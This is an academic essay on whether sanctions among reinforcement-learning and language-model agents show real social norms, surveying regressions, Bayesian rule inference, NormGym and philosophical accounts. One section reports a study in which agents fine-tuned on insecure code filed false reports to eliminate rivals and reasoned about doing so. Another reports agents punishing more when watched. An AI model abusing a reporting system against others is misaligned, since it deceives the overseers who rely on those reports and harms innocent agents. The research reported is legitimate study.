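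Agents that never zap provide no information about *b* when every agent has its own intercept. The estimate describes only the agents that zap, so the analyst should report how many do and, with enough data, estimate *b* for each of them. In the orchard with a single armed agent, a large *b* would describe that agent's habits, whereas a shared norm should produce a positive *b* in many agents.

The analyst should fit the model to each run separately and calculate the error bar from the runs' values of *b*. The model corrects only for what the analyst has recorded. For example, an envious agent of the kind Hughes and colleagues built would still produce a positive *b* if deviators tended to be richer, unless the model also included the target's recent reward. A better safeguard against unrecorded causes is to add planted deviators, agents that the experimenter has programmed to deviate at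 random times.

### Reports on violators and reports on rivals

The same ambiguity arises when language-model agents can report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated three competitive settings with explicit norms. Marketing agents competed for votes on their social media posts, chatbots competed for users' preferences, and fishing agents shared a lake. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the reported agent for the rest of the 15 rounds.

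Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". In the main experiment, the researchers had fine-tuned these agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. The "good" agents had trained on sound advice and secure code. A separate AI judge flagged agents for breaking the norms, and the researchers counted a report as accurate if the judge had flagged the reported agent.

The bad agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing setting, but a much larger share were false in the marketing and chatbot settings, where the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what each reporter stood to gain. A marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the norms, while a fishing agent gains most from removing those who overfish. If they are right, the accurate reports were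 just as self-interested as the false ones. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors.

Instructions could change this pattern. When bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, they filed many false reports in the fishing setting too, and most of the agents there were gone within three rounds.

The judge made mistakes, but they probably don't explain the main result. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81 to 89 percent of agents, and the cheaper judge tended to miss violations. Some reports counted as false were therefore probably against real violators, but this applies to good and bad reporters alike.

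The averages show that many reports were against agents that had broken no norm, but not whether reporters singled out their strongest rivals. The share of accurate reports also depends on how common violators were. If most fishing agents overfished, even random reports would usually have been accurate.

Retaliation is unlikely in the simplest version, because a reported agent is removed at once and nobody learns who reported whom. Competition is harder to rule out. Marketing agents see only the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts of the previous round, so they can check only the posts of their most successful rivals. Ye and Steinhardt have released their code and data, which may allow a version of the regression that replaces deviations with norm violations and contested food with the target's vote count. If reporters were trying to eliminate competition, agents with more votes should have drawn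 more reports, even among those that broke no norm and whose posts were visible.

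## Inferring the rule from the sanctions one sees

A regression tests only the explanations that an analyst has thought to include. Another test is whether a newcomer that sees agents zap one another, but doesn't know why, can work out the rule and predict which behavior will draw a zap in situations it has never seen. The newcomer should be able to do this if the zaps follow a rule, but not if agents fire at random.

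The classifier in a CNM agent predicts zaps, but it outputs only a number for each image, and several rules could produce the same numbers. An observer learns more by comparing explicit candidate rules.

### Two candidate rules

Suppose a newcomer to Allelopathic Harvest is considering two rules, "free riding is punished" and "standing near ripe berries is punished". It assumes that agents zap rule-breakers at 15 percent of opportunities and other targets at 2 percent, because some zaps have other causes.

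| Target | Chance of a zap under the free-riding rule | Chance of a zap under the berry rule | What a zap does to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| free rider far from berries | 0.15 | 0.02 | 7.5 to 1 for the free-riding rule |
| planter near ripe berries | 0.02 | 0.15 | 7.5 to 1 for the berry rule |
| free rider near ripe berries | 0.15 | 0.15 | nothing |
| planter far from berries | 0.02 | 0.02 | nothing |

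By Bayes' rule, the newcomer should multiply its odds in favor of the free-riding rule by the probability of what it just saw under that rule, divided by the probability under the other rule. If it starts with even odds, seeing one zap on a free rider far from berries raises them to 7.5 to 1, which makes the free-riding rule 88 percent likely. A second such zap raises them to about 56 to 1. When agents leave a free rider far from berries alone, the odds shift toward the other rule by a factor of only 0.98/0.85, or about 1.15, so it takes about 14 such observations to cancel one zap.

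Only cases where the two rules disagree are informative. In the earlier invented log of agents competing for berries, 112 of the 140 zaps hit free riders near contested food or planters away from it, so they can't help the newcomer choose between the rules. A longer log of the same kind would mostly add more of these cases. The other 400 opportunities favor the berry rule by more than 10¹⁸ to 1, although this figure is far too high because it treats every opportunity as independent. An experimenter can create informative cases by sending a planter to stand beside ripe berries or a free rider to wander away from them.

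### Earlier algorithms

In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues used this form of Bayes' rule for agents that travel between the points of a network. They compare each candidate rule with the hypothesis that there are no norms, so that a poor rule isn't accepted just because the only alternative is worse. Their model also allows a small chance of punishment unrelated to any norm, like the 2 percent in the example.

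Some rules are impossible to tell apart. If an agent can get from A to D only through B or C, a ban on going from A to B has the same effect as a duty to go from A to C. In Allelopathic Harvest, a rule against free riding is almost as hard to distinguish from a rule against being grey, since grey agents are usually free riders. An experimenter could separate the two by changing an agent's color without changing what it does.

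Earlier algorithms used less of the evidence. Tony Savarimuthu and colleagues had agents watch for sanctions and search for the situations that led to them, which is difficult when almost everyone complies. Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi had agents infer rules from what others always did or avoided. The simplest form of this method works only if everyone complies. Cranefield and his co-authors, who include these three researchers, used both sanctions and observed behaviour as evidence.

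Duties are harder than prohibitions to infer from sanctions, because agents are punished for something they did not do. A free rider, for example, is zapped for failing to plant. The last thing it did before the zap was probably to eat a berry, so a newcomer could easily conclude that the group forbids eating.

### Learning from compliance alone

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn rules without any sanctions. Their world combines parts of three Melting Pot games, and its agents eat apples, clean a river and have their own territories. Three experienced agents follow five rules. One forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another obliges cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 percent polluted. A newcomer has 300 steps to find these rules among 68 candidates.

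The newcomer assumes that the other agents want reward but also obey shared rules. For each candidate rule, it calculates how likely their actions would be if that rule were in force. An agent that walks past apples in someone else's territory gives up reward for no obvious reason, so the newcomer assigns a higher probability to the rule against taking them.

By the end, the newcomer had identified 83 percent of the true rules with at least 95 percent confidence, on average over 13 runs. But only 32 percent of the rules it was this sure of were true, or roughly four true rules and nine false ones. A quarter of the way through, it had identified fewer of the true rules, but 47 percent of the rules it was sure of were true.

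Some of the false rules covered situations that never arose. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents may not move when the river is more than 55 percent polluted, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. The newcomer also updated its belief in each candidate rule separately, so it accepted overlapping rules that explained the same behavior. It often missed a real duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because the agent that owed the payment had trouble catching up with the cleaner.

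Sanctions could correct some of these mistakes. If an agent moved while the river was very dirty and nobody reacted, that would be evidence against the supposed ban. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. Their own agents have a reason to comply without sanctions, because they incur an internal penalty for breaking any rule they believe in.

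Groups of three such learners also came to agree on rules when none knew any at the start, and many of these rules served no purpose. These rules are conventions under the working definition because no agent punishes departures from them.

### NormGym

In NormGym, Li and colleagues give a newcomer both compliant behavior and public sanctions to learn from. The 50 arbitrary rules fall into four families:

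- The 12 access rules say where an agent may go. One forbids leaving by the left door.
- The 11 procedure rules say how or when it may act. One forbids moving on two turns in a row.
- The 16 coordination rules prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- The 11 allocation rules govern shared resources. One assigns an exit to each shirt color.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with a hidden rule. At least one of the other agents ignores the rule, so the newcomer can observe violations. At each step, it can revise a written statement of what it thinks the rule is. It then takes the final version, which it can no longer change, into three new episodes in the café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library.

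In each test, the newcomer must reach a destination and then leave. Li and colleagues arrange the scene so that taking the shortest route breaks the rule. A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches the destination and leaves without ever breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
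| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best reinforcement learner trained from scratch | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it knew the rule, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule. The small drop in new settings suggests that the best models learned something that was not tied to the café. The human figure is less comparable because Li and colleagues report only the best result for each rule. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, so about four people tried each one. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person does.

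The reinforcement learners show why the measure has to include the task. A measure that counted only violations would rate an agent that never moves as perfectly compliant. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule, for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed every task in the café but achieved only 6.7 percent joint success. With the penalties, its task score fell to 10.7 percent, and joint success rose only to 8.0 percent. It waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes it only waited.

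### Learning from one's own sanctions and from others'

The models' written beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after permitted behavior. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the models kept breaking the rules and being sanctioned after that.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over 56 steps it saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule go unpunished, and it changed its mind only when it was sanctioned for one of its own moves. NormGym sanctions every violation, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to reject the belief. Even if agents punished only 15 percent of violations, as in the berry example, and the moves were independent, 173 unpunished moves would shift the odds against the belief by about 50 billion to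 1.

The difference may come partly from how the models received the evidence. The text prompt states when the newcomer has been sanctioned, and the newcomer's memory records this for each step, while the marks on other agents appear in the picture. Most human participants reported learning from watching others, or equally from watching and from their own violations.

A newcomer can also succeed with a partly wrong belief, because obeying an unnecessary restriction is not a violation. Li and colleagues split the models' final beliefs into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. In Opus 5's beliefs, 43 percent of the rules were unsupported additions and another 29 percent just restated the task. For one queueing rule, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

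The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only imitating the other agents. For eight rules on which it had a perfect score, they gave all the other agents an extra habit that never drew a sanction. The model kept its perfect score on six of the rules and never named the habit as the rule. In one of the two failures, the other agents paused after every move. The model took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the real rule, which was about a door.

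Training improved specific skills much more than the ability to learn a rule through interaction. After a small model practiced picking the hidden rule from a list, its accuracy on unfamiliar rules rose from 16.6 to 47.0 percent, but its joint success in the full test was only 3.9 percent. Training in both choosing and judging moves led to 13.7 percent joint success. None of the training made the models much better at learning from what happened to others.

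In NormGym, the environment issues the sanctions and the other agents follow a script. A perfect score would therefore show that a newcomer can learn a norm from clear and reliable sanctions, but it would not be evidence that agents left to themselves would develop a norm or sanction each other.

### Sanctions that explain little

In the debates that Wynn and colleagues set up, other agents impose the sanctions, although the researchers gave those agents the rule to enforce. The 48 rules include requirements such as adding a check mark or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". If a newcomer's answer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response", so the newcomer has to work out which feature of its answer was wrong.

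A newcomer that could look back only at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rules, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. The researchers then tried four designs for a component that edits the newcomer's answers before it sends them. The design that did best on average rewrites each answer to resemble the established agents' conversations. Its answers followed the rule 61 percent of the time, although it never states the rule. So a newcomer can comply fairly well without inferring a rule.

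Another design uses the sanctions directly by comparing the established agents' messages with the newcomer's refused answers. Designs that used sanctions copied somewhat fewer unenforced habits but still copied many. In one community, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the editing component inferred that answers also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

The habits belonged to individual agents, so the debates could show that an agent may leave out the star and still take part. But a newcomer that copies everything produces no such evidence itself, because its answers all contain both the lightning bolt and the star, and their acceptance fits either rule equally well.

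The rules also differed in how hard they were to follow. Answers satisfied rules about inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61 percent of the time, but satisfied rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17 percent of the time. Models may break the counting rules because they count badly, even if they have inferred the rule. Telling the model the rule, as in NormGym, would help distinguish failure to infer it from failure to follow it.

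Other sanctions can include the rule, which leaves much less to infer. In Sarkar and colleagues' farming village, a critic may tell the newcomer which fruit it wrongly picked and which one the community expects, or name the chieftain it disobeyed. A zap comes with no explanation, so an observer has to compare many zaps to infer the rule.

### Recovering a rule from a trained group's zaps

None of these studies tried to recover a rule from the zaps of reinforcement learners that had developed their own pattern of punishment. An analyst could do so by having an observer, either a language model or a program that compares candidate rules, infer a rule from part of a group's log. The analyst would then use that rule to predict zaps in later episodes, and add planted agents in situations where the leading candidates predict different zaps. The analyst would have to do this separately for each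 run.

Models often add rules that the evidence doesn't support, so the analyst should also give the observer a copy of the log with the zaps shuffled randomly among the opportunities. If the observer confidently gives a rule for the shuffled log too, its first answer is weak evidence for a rule. The analyst can also test the observer on the taboo-berry world, where the rule is known.

Failing to recover a rule is weak evidence that none exists, since the best model in NormGym failed almost half of the tests even though every test had a rule to find. Correctly predicting zaps in new situations is stronger evidence that they follow a rule. But that rule could be "standing near ripe berries is punished". Agents competing for food would produce that pattern without disapproving of anything.

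## Whether a measured pattern of sanctioning shows that a norm exists

If someone can predict a group's zaps, the zaps follow a regular pattern. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether such a pattern is a norm. Some define a norm as a pattern of punishment, so a good enough log of zaps could show that one exists. Others define it as a set of expectations or attitudes, for which the log is only indirect evidence. The working definition, a shared division of behavior into approved and disapproved that sanctions uphold, is closer to the definitions based on punishment.

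### Norms as patterns of punishment

The simplest of these accounts comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Axelrod held in 1986 that a norm exists if people follow a regular pattern of behavior and others punish them when they don't. An analyst can apply this definition to a log without knowing what anyone thinks, which makes it attractive for studying software agents. But it places no limit on who does the punishing, so there would be a norm against trespassing in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, where only one agent had a beam and used it to keep the other eleven out of its territory.

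Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, model a society in which ordinary people do all the enforcing. They show that collective punishment, in which many individuals independently refuse to deal with a wrongdoer, can deter wrongdoing on its own. Gold Rush California and medieval Iceland apparently kept order this way. One person's refusal does little harm to a cheat, so collective punishment works only if enough people treat the same acts as wrong. Evidence for such a norm therefore has to include agreement among the punishers about which acts are wrong.

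Leibo and colleagues also require the sanctioning to be conventional. In their 2026 theory, behavior is normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The behavior itself need not be conventional. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, the longer 2024 version of the theory, gives the example of skilled woodworking. Other people approve of it, but woodworkers copy a technique partly because it makes things stable, and would do so even if it were not customary.

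### Changing the precedents

A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. To make this testable, Leibo and colleagues imagine editing an actor's memory. Suppose the actor remembers people responding to some situation with action *a*. The edit replaces a fraction *f* of those memories with a different action, *a*′. If *m* is the original memory and *m*′ is the memory after a complete replacement (*f* = 1), an actor that is sensitive to convention satisfies

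*p*(*a* | *m*′) < *p*(*a* | *m*) and *p*(*a*′ | *m*′) > *p*(*a* | *m*′).

The probability of *a*′ must also rise steadily with *f*. In the 2024 paper's example, if all of someone's memories of people saying "hello" were replaced with memories of people saying "duck duck duck", that person would start greeting people that way.

Here, *a* could be zapping red planters and *a*′ zapping green ones. Reinforcement learners don't have a list of memories to edit, but for CNM agents the public record plays a similar role. An analyst could copy a partly trained group several times and, in each copy, swap the colors in a different fraction of the recorded zaps before the classifiers learn from them. If the punishment is conventional, larger fractions should lead to more zaps at green planters. If agents zap red planters only to reach their berries, the swaps should make little difference.

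None of the studies described here did this. The CNM runs are partial evidence, since groups with identical settings settled on different colors, which suggests that what they later punished depended on early accidents. But once the researchers froze the classifiers, editing the record could no longer change what they classified as approved. Leibo and colleagues allow that people may absorb some precedents so thoroughly that these change only slowly, but a frozen classifier cannot change at all.

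The taboo-berry agents fail the test because the environment rewards a zap on a marked agent whatever the other agents punish. Changing the precedents would not change which zaps are rewarded. The 2024 paper also rules out patterns that people reproduce because they are the best way to get some result. Behavior learned by trial and error can still pass if it is rewarded because of what others do. For example, the paper counts a driver who learns to keep right because everyone else does.

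"Generically" means that the pattern holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers, unlike a family's way of celebrating birthdays. Leibo and colleagues require this because friends and relatives often treat one another according to their shared history, while a norm should also apply to people without one. Sixteen agents that have trained together for hundreds of millions of steps are hardly strangers. But the 2024 paper also describes generic scope as the widest in a society, with everyone taking part, which could mean all sixteen agents here. An analyst can still test the requirement by bringing in agents from another run, as Melting Pot's resident scenarios do. If the residents zap outsiders and one another equally often for planting the wrong color, the rule doesn't depend on whether the agents know each other.

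Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, object to basing norms on conventions at all. They argue that the two differ in kind and function, so it is a serious mistake to assimilate them. The members of a group might all punish cruelty, and might continue even if they forgot that anyone else ever had. Their punishment would not depend on precedent, so it would fail the test, yet it seems natural to say that the group has a norm against cruelty. One answer is that the members share a moral rule rather than a social norm, a distinction that even some opponents of sanction-based accounts draw.

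### Norms as expectations and attitudes

One of those opponents is the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm by what people believe and prefer. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it, provided that two things hold:

- They believe that enough others follow it.
- They believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and for some people also that these others may reward or punish them.

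A norm can therefore exist without punishment. The norm changes how people rank the outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player's favorite outcome is to defect while the partner cooperates. A norm follower likes mutual cooperation best and mutual defection second best, so it will cooperate if it expects the partner to cooperate.

Bicchieri argues that behavior alone cannot reveal such a norm. If nobody in a group does something, a rule may forbid it, or nobody may want to do it. One of her examples is the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay, and they hunted alone so they would not have to share. An observer would have seen little sharing or repayment, even though norms of reciprocity were the reason people hid.

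Agents that have just planted the wrong color might stay out of the beam's reach, so a log would record few zaps against them. An analyst can check for this by comparing how far deviators and conformers stay from other agents.

Bicchieri's approach makes it more reasonable to look for beliefs in a small neural network, because she treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which need not be conscious and which show in what someone would do if circumstances changed. For example, one can ask whether a truthful person would still tell the truth if everyone else lied. Similarly, an analyst could switch off learning and place a trained planter among agents that neither plant nor zap. If it soon stopped planting, its compliance would seem to depend on what others do. If it kept planting, its behavior would look more like brushing one's teeth every morning regardless of what others do, which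 is Bicchieri's example of a shared habit that is not a norm.

This covers only the first of her two conditions. A CNM agent's closest equivalent to the second is a classifier that predicts punishment, but expecting to be punished is different from believing that others think one ought to comply.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar distinction in 1961. As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) quote him, people accept a rule when they are disposed to take it as a guide to their own conduct and as a standard for criticism. Hart called this the internal point of view and contrasted it with the view of an outsider who only predicts what will bring a penalty. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood similarly describe norms as "clusters of normative attitudes" whose function is to let people hold one another accountable. These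 accounts explain why a norm, unlike a forecast of punishment, gives people grounds for complaint.

A CNM agent meets about half of Hart's requirement. It applies a standard when it punishes others, as an insider would, but it complies with that standard only to avoid the penalty for being zapped, which is an outsider's reason.

Defenders of sanction-based accounts can reply that defining norms in terms of attitudes assumes too much. *Norms-like Patterns*, a set of lecture notes, points out that such definitions make it true by definition that following a norm requires normative attitudes. An analyst who adopts one would first need a theory of what an attitude in a neural network is, which a log of zaps cannot provide. The contrast with Hart is also less sharp than it looks. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that in Hart's original text, criticizing rule-breakers seems to be part of what makes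 a rule exist, as well as a result of accepting it.

### Signals instead of punishments

Another account of norms requires neither attitudes nor punishment. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) develops a theory that Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay proposed in 2019. In this theory, a norm consists of a prescription for what a player should do on seeing each signal and a description of what the other player will do. The standard example is a traffic light.

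Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. If both stop, each gets 3 points. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get nothing. Without a signal, the best equilibrium is for each driver to stop at random two times in three, which earns each of them 2.33 points on average. Now suppose lights show red to both drivers 40 percent of the time, and otherwise show red to one and green to the other. A driver who sees green knows the other will stop, so going is best. A driver who sees red knows there is a 57 percent chance that the other sees red too, so stopping earns 2.14 points on average and going earns 2.00. Each driver therefore does best by obeying the lights as long as the other does, and each earns 2.55 points on average.

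Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because a shared signal correlates the players' choices. The model includes no punishment. The norm can spread because prescriptions that earn more than average gain followers. It is also partly arbitrary, because if both drivers see red less often, a population can settle on the opposite norm of going on red and stopping on green.

This shows that people can resolve some conflicts of interest without sanctions. But the signal alone must make disobedience unprofitable, which gets harder as the temptation to disobey grows. In the example, obeying is rational only if both lights are red less than half the time. If the driver who goes alone got 5 points, the limit would be 20 percent. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, no signal can make cooperation rational, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Free riding in a well-planted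 field is much like that, because the planter gets so little of the extra harvest. A signal could help agents choose a color, but something else would have to motivate them to plant.

Under the working definition, the traffic-light rule would be a convention. This is partly a choice of words, but it matters in practice because a group can coordinate reliably without any zaps for an analyst to measure.

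### A price, a feud and a protection racket

Consistent punishment of one kind of behavior probably isn't enough to show that a norm exists, because a price also consistently follows one kind of behavior. A parking garage charges everyone who parks there and nobody else, but its owner does not disapprove of parking. The taboo-berry world is similar in some ways. An agent gains 15 points each time it zaps a violator, so it benefits when others break the taboo, as the garage owner does when people park.

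The working definition excludes prices by requiring sanctions, which convey disapproval. But a count of zaps doesn't show whether they convey disapproval, and Leibo and colleagues' formal test doesn't distinguish sanctions from prices either. Under that test, something works as a sanction if seeing or remembering it makes an actor less likely to do what the target did. Seeing someone pay a high price can have the same effect.

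A better test is whether punishment depends on fault or only on the loss to the group. The 2024 paper describes a study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd among the Turkana, cattle herders in Kenya who go on raids together. Participants heard about a warrior who had contributed too little to a fight. They more often endorsed penalties, such as criticizing him or refusing to lend him an animal, if he was a coward than if he was unskilled. If only his poor contribution had mattered, they would have treated the two cases alike. In Allelopathic Harvest, an analyst could compare how often agents zap free riders that had unripe plants within reach and free riders that had none. If agents mainly zap those that could have planted, the zaps look more like blame.

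When two families feud for generations, relatives who were never harmed take part, and each attack follows earlier ones, so the log would show third-party punishment with plenty of precedent. But the attackers choose targets by family, so they may hit someone who has done nothing and spare a cousin who has killed. Comparing zap rates for the same act by different agents would reveal this bias. A feud can still involve a norm, though not one against killing. Bicchieri mentions norms of revenge that bind members of a kinship group but don't apply if the death was an accident. Evidence for such a norm would be relatives shaming someone who fails to take revenge.

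In a protection racket, a gang punishes every shopkeeper who refuses to pay and no others. Punishment depends on what the target did, and everyone in the neighborhood knows the rule, so Axelrod's definition seems to count paying as a norm. Leibo and colleagues can exclude this case because only the gang punishes, so the pattern of punishment isn't generic.

Now suppose the shopkeepers start shunning anyone who doesn't pay, because the others shun non-payers and each is afraid to be the exception. Punishment has become widespread and depends on precedent, so Leibo and colleagues would have to call this a norm. Neither Hart nor Brennan and colleagues would, unless the shopkeepers also accepted the rule. On Bicchieri's account, whether this is a norm depends on whether fear leads people to prefer compliance only when others comply. She does not require people to like their norms, as in her example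 of women who wear a veil because each wrongly thinks the others approve.

### Norms that nobody enforces

A log may contain no punishment because nobody deviates. The working definition can cover this case if "upheld by sanctions" means that agents would zap anyone who deviated.

A rule that people follow but would not enforce is harder to accommodate. Bicchieri holds that social norms "may not be enforced at all", because some people regard others' expectations as legitimate and need no further reason to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites older anthropological work for the claim that not all social norms involve sanctions. It adds that people often comply even when they are anonymous and almost certain not to get caught.

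Bendor and Swistak (2001) argue in *The Evolution of Norms* that if breaking a rule never triggers any punishment, the rule is completely discretionary and "has no binding force". Their case is stronger if punishment includes mild reactions. Leibo and colleagues count frowns and gossip as sanctions, and by that definition few human norms go entirely unenforced. But such a broad definition makes the claim harder to test, because almost any reaction could count as punishment. Researchers who study people would also have to record much more than fines.

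Compliance when no enforcer is present does not show that a norm can arise without sanctions. Agents from the silly-rule condition avoided the harmless taboo berry even in an empty room, but they had learned to do so from earlier punishment, and by then the avoidance may have been only a habit. The example shows that sanctions can have lasting effects.

A lack of visible punishment is weak evidence against a norm among people, but it is stronger evidence in a game where the beam is the only designated way to punish. If agents repeatedly leave planted deviators alone when they have the time and range to zap them, the group probably has no norm in the working sense, though it may still follow conventions.

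### The motive that the experimenters supplied

A skeptic may accept all of these tests and still object that the experimenters built the result into the rewards. Köster and colleagues reward agents for punishing marked targets, and Vinitsky and colleagues reward them for agreeing with the group, so it is no surprise that the agents learn to do so.

Leibo and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, raise a version of this objection. Reward-based theories depend on numbers the modeler chooses, and the researchers warn that small shifts in the ordering of these numbers can change the result dramatically. In the taboo-berry world, for example, agents would have no direct reason to enforce the taboo if they earned no reward for correct zaps.

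The objection is stronger against the taboo-berry study, where the reward specifies what to punish, than against the CNM study. The CNM pseudoreward encourages agents only to punish what others punish, so the researchers did not decide whether a group would settle on red, green or blue.

Defenders can also reply that people seem to have a similar motive. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) write that humans tend from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities. Leibo's group (2024) cites evidence that anger and outrage motivate at least some punishment, and suggests that people learn from others what to be angry about. If so, a built-in reward for punishing with the group may be a fair simplification of human psychology.

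Even so, the reply doesn't explain where the motive comes from. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, make the same complaint about theories of law that assume people like to obey the law without explaining how that preference arises. The reply also doesn't show that the human motive has the form CNM gives it. People who get angry at cheats may be reacting to the harm, and might be less willing to punish a harmless act because others did. Finally, evidence about people is of little help in judging whether ordinary reinforcement learners would ever develop such a motive without a designer to add it.

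Leibo and colleagues avoid specifying rewards, but their agents are language models that have already learned from human culture, including many examples of people disapproving of one another. The researchers accept that their approach therefore explains less about how culture first arose. A norm that appears among these agents could come from their training data, just as a norm among CNM agents depends on the pseudoreward.

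### Whether the punisher's motive matters

People may punish to improve their own reputation. The 2024 paper suggests that they often do it to show which group they belong to, for instance by sharing an angry post. It argues that onlookers learn the same thing about what is acceptable whatever the punisher's motive. If so, punishment can uphold a norm even when the motive is selfish.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tried to separate reputation from other motives for punishment. Their agents ran on the language model GPT-4o and played a game that Jillian Jordan and colleagues had used with people in 2016. A player with $10 shared none of it with a second player. An uninvolved agent could then pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. Afterward, a new player decided how much money to entrust to that agent, which received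 three times the amount and chose how much to return.

As in the study with people, agents that had punished were trusted with about 22 percent more money and also returned a larger share, so punishment was an accurate signal of trustworthiness. Of the agents, 64.8 percent punished when they knew that the new player would learn of their decision, compared with 48.9 percent when they knew it would stay private.

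Cross and colleagues attribute the difference of 16 percentage points to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic moral motives. The difference is good evidence that being observed mattered to these agents. The remaining punishment is harder to interpret because the researchers gave each agent a written personality and asked it to reflect on its approach to trust and fairness. Without the personalities, every agent punished. The rate of punishment in private may therefore largely reflect how the personalities were distributed, in which case this motive too was built in. Since the agents are language models, the figures only predict how people would behave, as the researchers intended.

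An agent's motive for zapping matters because it helps show whether the punishment would change if the others' standards changed. An agent that punishes for the sake of its reputation has to punish what its audience disapproves of, so its punishments follow the shared standard. An agent that zaps a rival to get a berry would do the same whatever anyone else thought. Both act for their own benefit, but only the reputation seeker helps to uphold a norm. Motive also affects how robust the norm is. If other groups behave like the agents in this game, about a quarter of their punishers would stop when nobody could see who punished.

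### How the two studies score

The taboo-berry and CNM studies provide different kinds of evidence, so a single verdict on whether they produced norms would leave out much of what they found. "Emergence" here means that a feature arose from the agents' interactions without the experimenters specifying it.

| Property | Taboo-berry study | CNM study |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Strong. Trained agents zap marked violators and seldom hit anyone else. | Partial. The classifiers predict zaps accurately, but may partly be detecting rivals near food. |
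| Third-party punishment | Yes, by design. The poison harms only the eater, though each correct zap also pays the zapper. | Unclear. Free riding slows ripening for everyone, and a zap can free up food. |
| Agreement among punishers | Yes, but every agent receives the same reward for zapping the same targets. | Yes, with help from a shared record and a reward for agreeing. |
| Conventionality | No. The same zaps would pay whatever the other agents punished. | Probably, while the classifiers are learning. After the freeze, new precedents cannot change them. |
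| Emergence | Only of the skills of enforcing and obeying. The experimenters chose the rule and the reward. | Of what the group punishes, but not of the motive to punish with the group. |
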